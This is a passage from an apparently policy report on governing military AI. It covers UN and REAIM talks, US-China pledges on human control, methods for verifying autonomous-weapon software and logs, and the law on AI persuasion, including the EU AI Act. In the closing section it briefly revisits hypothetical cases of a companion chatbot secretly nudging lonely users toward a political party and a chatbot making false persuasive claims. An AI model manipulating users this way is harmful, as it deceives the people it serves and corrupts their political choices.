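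The Assembly can also discuss matters that the CCW largely leaves aside. Bruun and colleagues describe two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where 96 states discussed police use of autonomous weapons and the risk of armed groups obtaining them. Most of the states still preferred the CCW as the main forum, at least for now.

Decision-support systems, which fall outside the CCW's characterisation, are discussed mainly in broader talks on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed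 the previous summit's document in 2024.

The United States issued its own Political Declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. These countries promise, among other things, to review whether their weapons are legal, test AI systems rigorously and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The promises resemble the requirements of Directive 3000.09. Nobody can enforce them, but a small army without its own policy could use them as a checklist.

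The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that medium-sized powers should continue the REAIM process however much Washington and Beijing take part, and should take over some of the training that the Political Declaration used to provide. This is sensible, but it would help only armies that want to use AI carefully.

### Promises by leaders

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

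Either phrase could describe almost any weapon in use. A commander who launches a radar-hunting munition is "involved" in the decision, and Directive 3000.09 already requires more than that. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden said more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes a violation easier to define.

The two governments had announced a more practical measure, a channel for AI incidents, in September 2026. If an autonomous vessel rammed a ship in the South China Sea, the vessel's owner could use such a channel to say that the collision was a malfunction, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

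On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

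None of those subjects is specific to weapons, and Britain's position on armies will show how serious the plan is. The G20 is a promising forum because the United States, Russia, China, India and Turkey are all members. But it works by consensus, so Russia could block the Compact as it blocked the word "negotiate", and G20 declarations are not binding. The most likely success is an agreement to report incidents, which is a smaller concession for governments than giving up a weapon.

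### How to check a promise about software

Inspectors cannot tell from a drone's parts whether its software waits for a person's approval. Even if a test confirms that it does, the owner can install different software afterward.

States are also reluctant to show their software. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Even with access to the code, an inspector would have to test a neural network to find out which vehicles it will attack, because the network is mostly a long list of numbers and the inspector could not tell from reading them.

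Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software they had tested, which is a short string of characters computed from a file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. They could later compare this fingerprint with that of the software on drones picked at random. The method works only if the drone's computer accurately reports what it is running and the owner lets inspectors near its drones. Owners are unlikely to allow such access during a war.

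A weapon could keep a log of what its sensors detected, what it attacked and who approved the attack. To show later that nobody had altered the log, an army could give a neutral body a hash of each day's entries, which is a short code computed from them that doesn't reveal their contents. If somebody alleged a war crime, investigators could ask for the log and check it against the hash. But many drones destroy themselves when they attack, and jamming can prevent them from sending their records first. An army could also leave an attack out of the log. And a record that an officer pressed "approve" doesn't show whether the officer understood what was on the screen.

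Test records can show how often a weapon chose the wrong target in trials. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, since 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> is about 5%. The result applies only to the version they tested and to conditions similar to those in the trials. An honest army would learn a lot from such tests, but a rival that sees the records cannot tell whether failures were left out.

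**Limits on numbers.** States can count large uncrewed ships and aircraft, as they once counted battleships. Small drones are much harder to count because armies use hundreds of thousands of them, and autonomous and piloted ones look the same. If 1% of a fleet secretly ran forbidden software and each inspection always detected it, checking 300 random drones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If an inspection detected it only one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 26%. Neither figure covers drones in a warehouse that the inspectors don't know about.

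**Limits on target types.** Breaches of a ban on autonomous attacks on people would leave more evidence than breaches of a general duty of human control. Investigators can see from bodies and wreckage that a drone attacked a lone soldier, and a small fragmentation charge would suggest that it was meant for people rather than tanks. They would still have to show that no person chose the victim. Heavy jamming at the time would be a clue, because it could have cut the operator's link to the drone. But the evidence would look much the same if the operator had already locked the target and the drone flew only the last stretch on its own.

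**Incident reporting.** Airlines share reports of near misses, which has made flying safer. An army that admits its drones mistake ambulances for troop carriers gives its enemy material for propaganda and may show it how to make a decoy. Military reports would therefore tend to cover accidents that happened in peacetime or that outsiders had already noticed. They would also miss errors the army never discovered, such as when it killed a farmer and counted him as a fighter.

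Checks on logs, test results and wreckage work better together, because an army that wants to cheat must make all three consistent. They would still be much weaker than chemical weapons inspections, in which a laboratory can find traces of the chemicals in a soil sample.

International limits do not always need good verification. Nobody inspects armies for blinding lasers, and most of the law of war depends on training, reputation and the fear of later trials. An unverified rule can shape what an army teaches its officers, but it does little to ease the security dilemma, because a rival cannot tell whether the army is obeying it.

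### Which laws cover hostile persuasion

Any agreement reached in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) will not limit propaganda chatbots, because the CCW restricts weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence", and a message that changes someone's mind is not violent. The law of war permits misinformation as a ruse against an enemy, though it forbids threats of violence meant mainly to terrorise civilians.

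In peacetime, international law forbids a state from coercing another in its internal affairs. Persuasion usually leaves people free to choose, and lawyers disagree about whether a secret disinformation campaign before an election counts as coercion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty, requires its members to prohibit propaganda for war. Several countries, including the United States, rejected or limited that requirement in order to protect free speech.

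The most direct rule against manipulative AI is in the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain harmful ways. The ban applies when a system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

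Of the cases discussed earlier, the companion app that secretly nudges lonely users towards a political party comes closest to violating this ban. A regulator could probably prove manipulation using the owner's instructions. Harm would be harder to prove, because changing one vote hardly injures the voter, and a court would have to decide whether damage to an election counts. An openly partisan chatbot that makes a mistaken claim about taxes would almost certainly be legal. A chatbot that persuades with a large number of factual claims, a third of them false, might also be legal if nobody intended the errors.

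The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. In practice, a European regulator can fine OpenAI or Meta, which have a lot of business to lose, but not a Chinese police department running an open-weight model on its own computers. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict European armies' psychological operations.

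Other rules regulate how persuasive messages are delivered or disguised, rather than the persuasion itself. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines unless this is obvious. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, which gives them a reason to look for swarms of fake accounts. EU law also bars sponsors from outside the Union from paying for political advertising in the three months before a vote, but this ban does not cover unpaid posts from fake accounts.

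American law protects political speech more strongly, so American regulators tend to act against particular methods. Before the January 2024 primary, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake recording of Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission then confirmed that its rules on automated calls cover AI voices, and it fined the consultant responsible $6 million. He was an American whom the authorities could identify, unlike most of the people behind the operations OpenAI has described.

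In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a treaty that addresses AI and democracy. Its parties must seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests. A state would probably describe its own influence operations that way.
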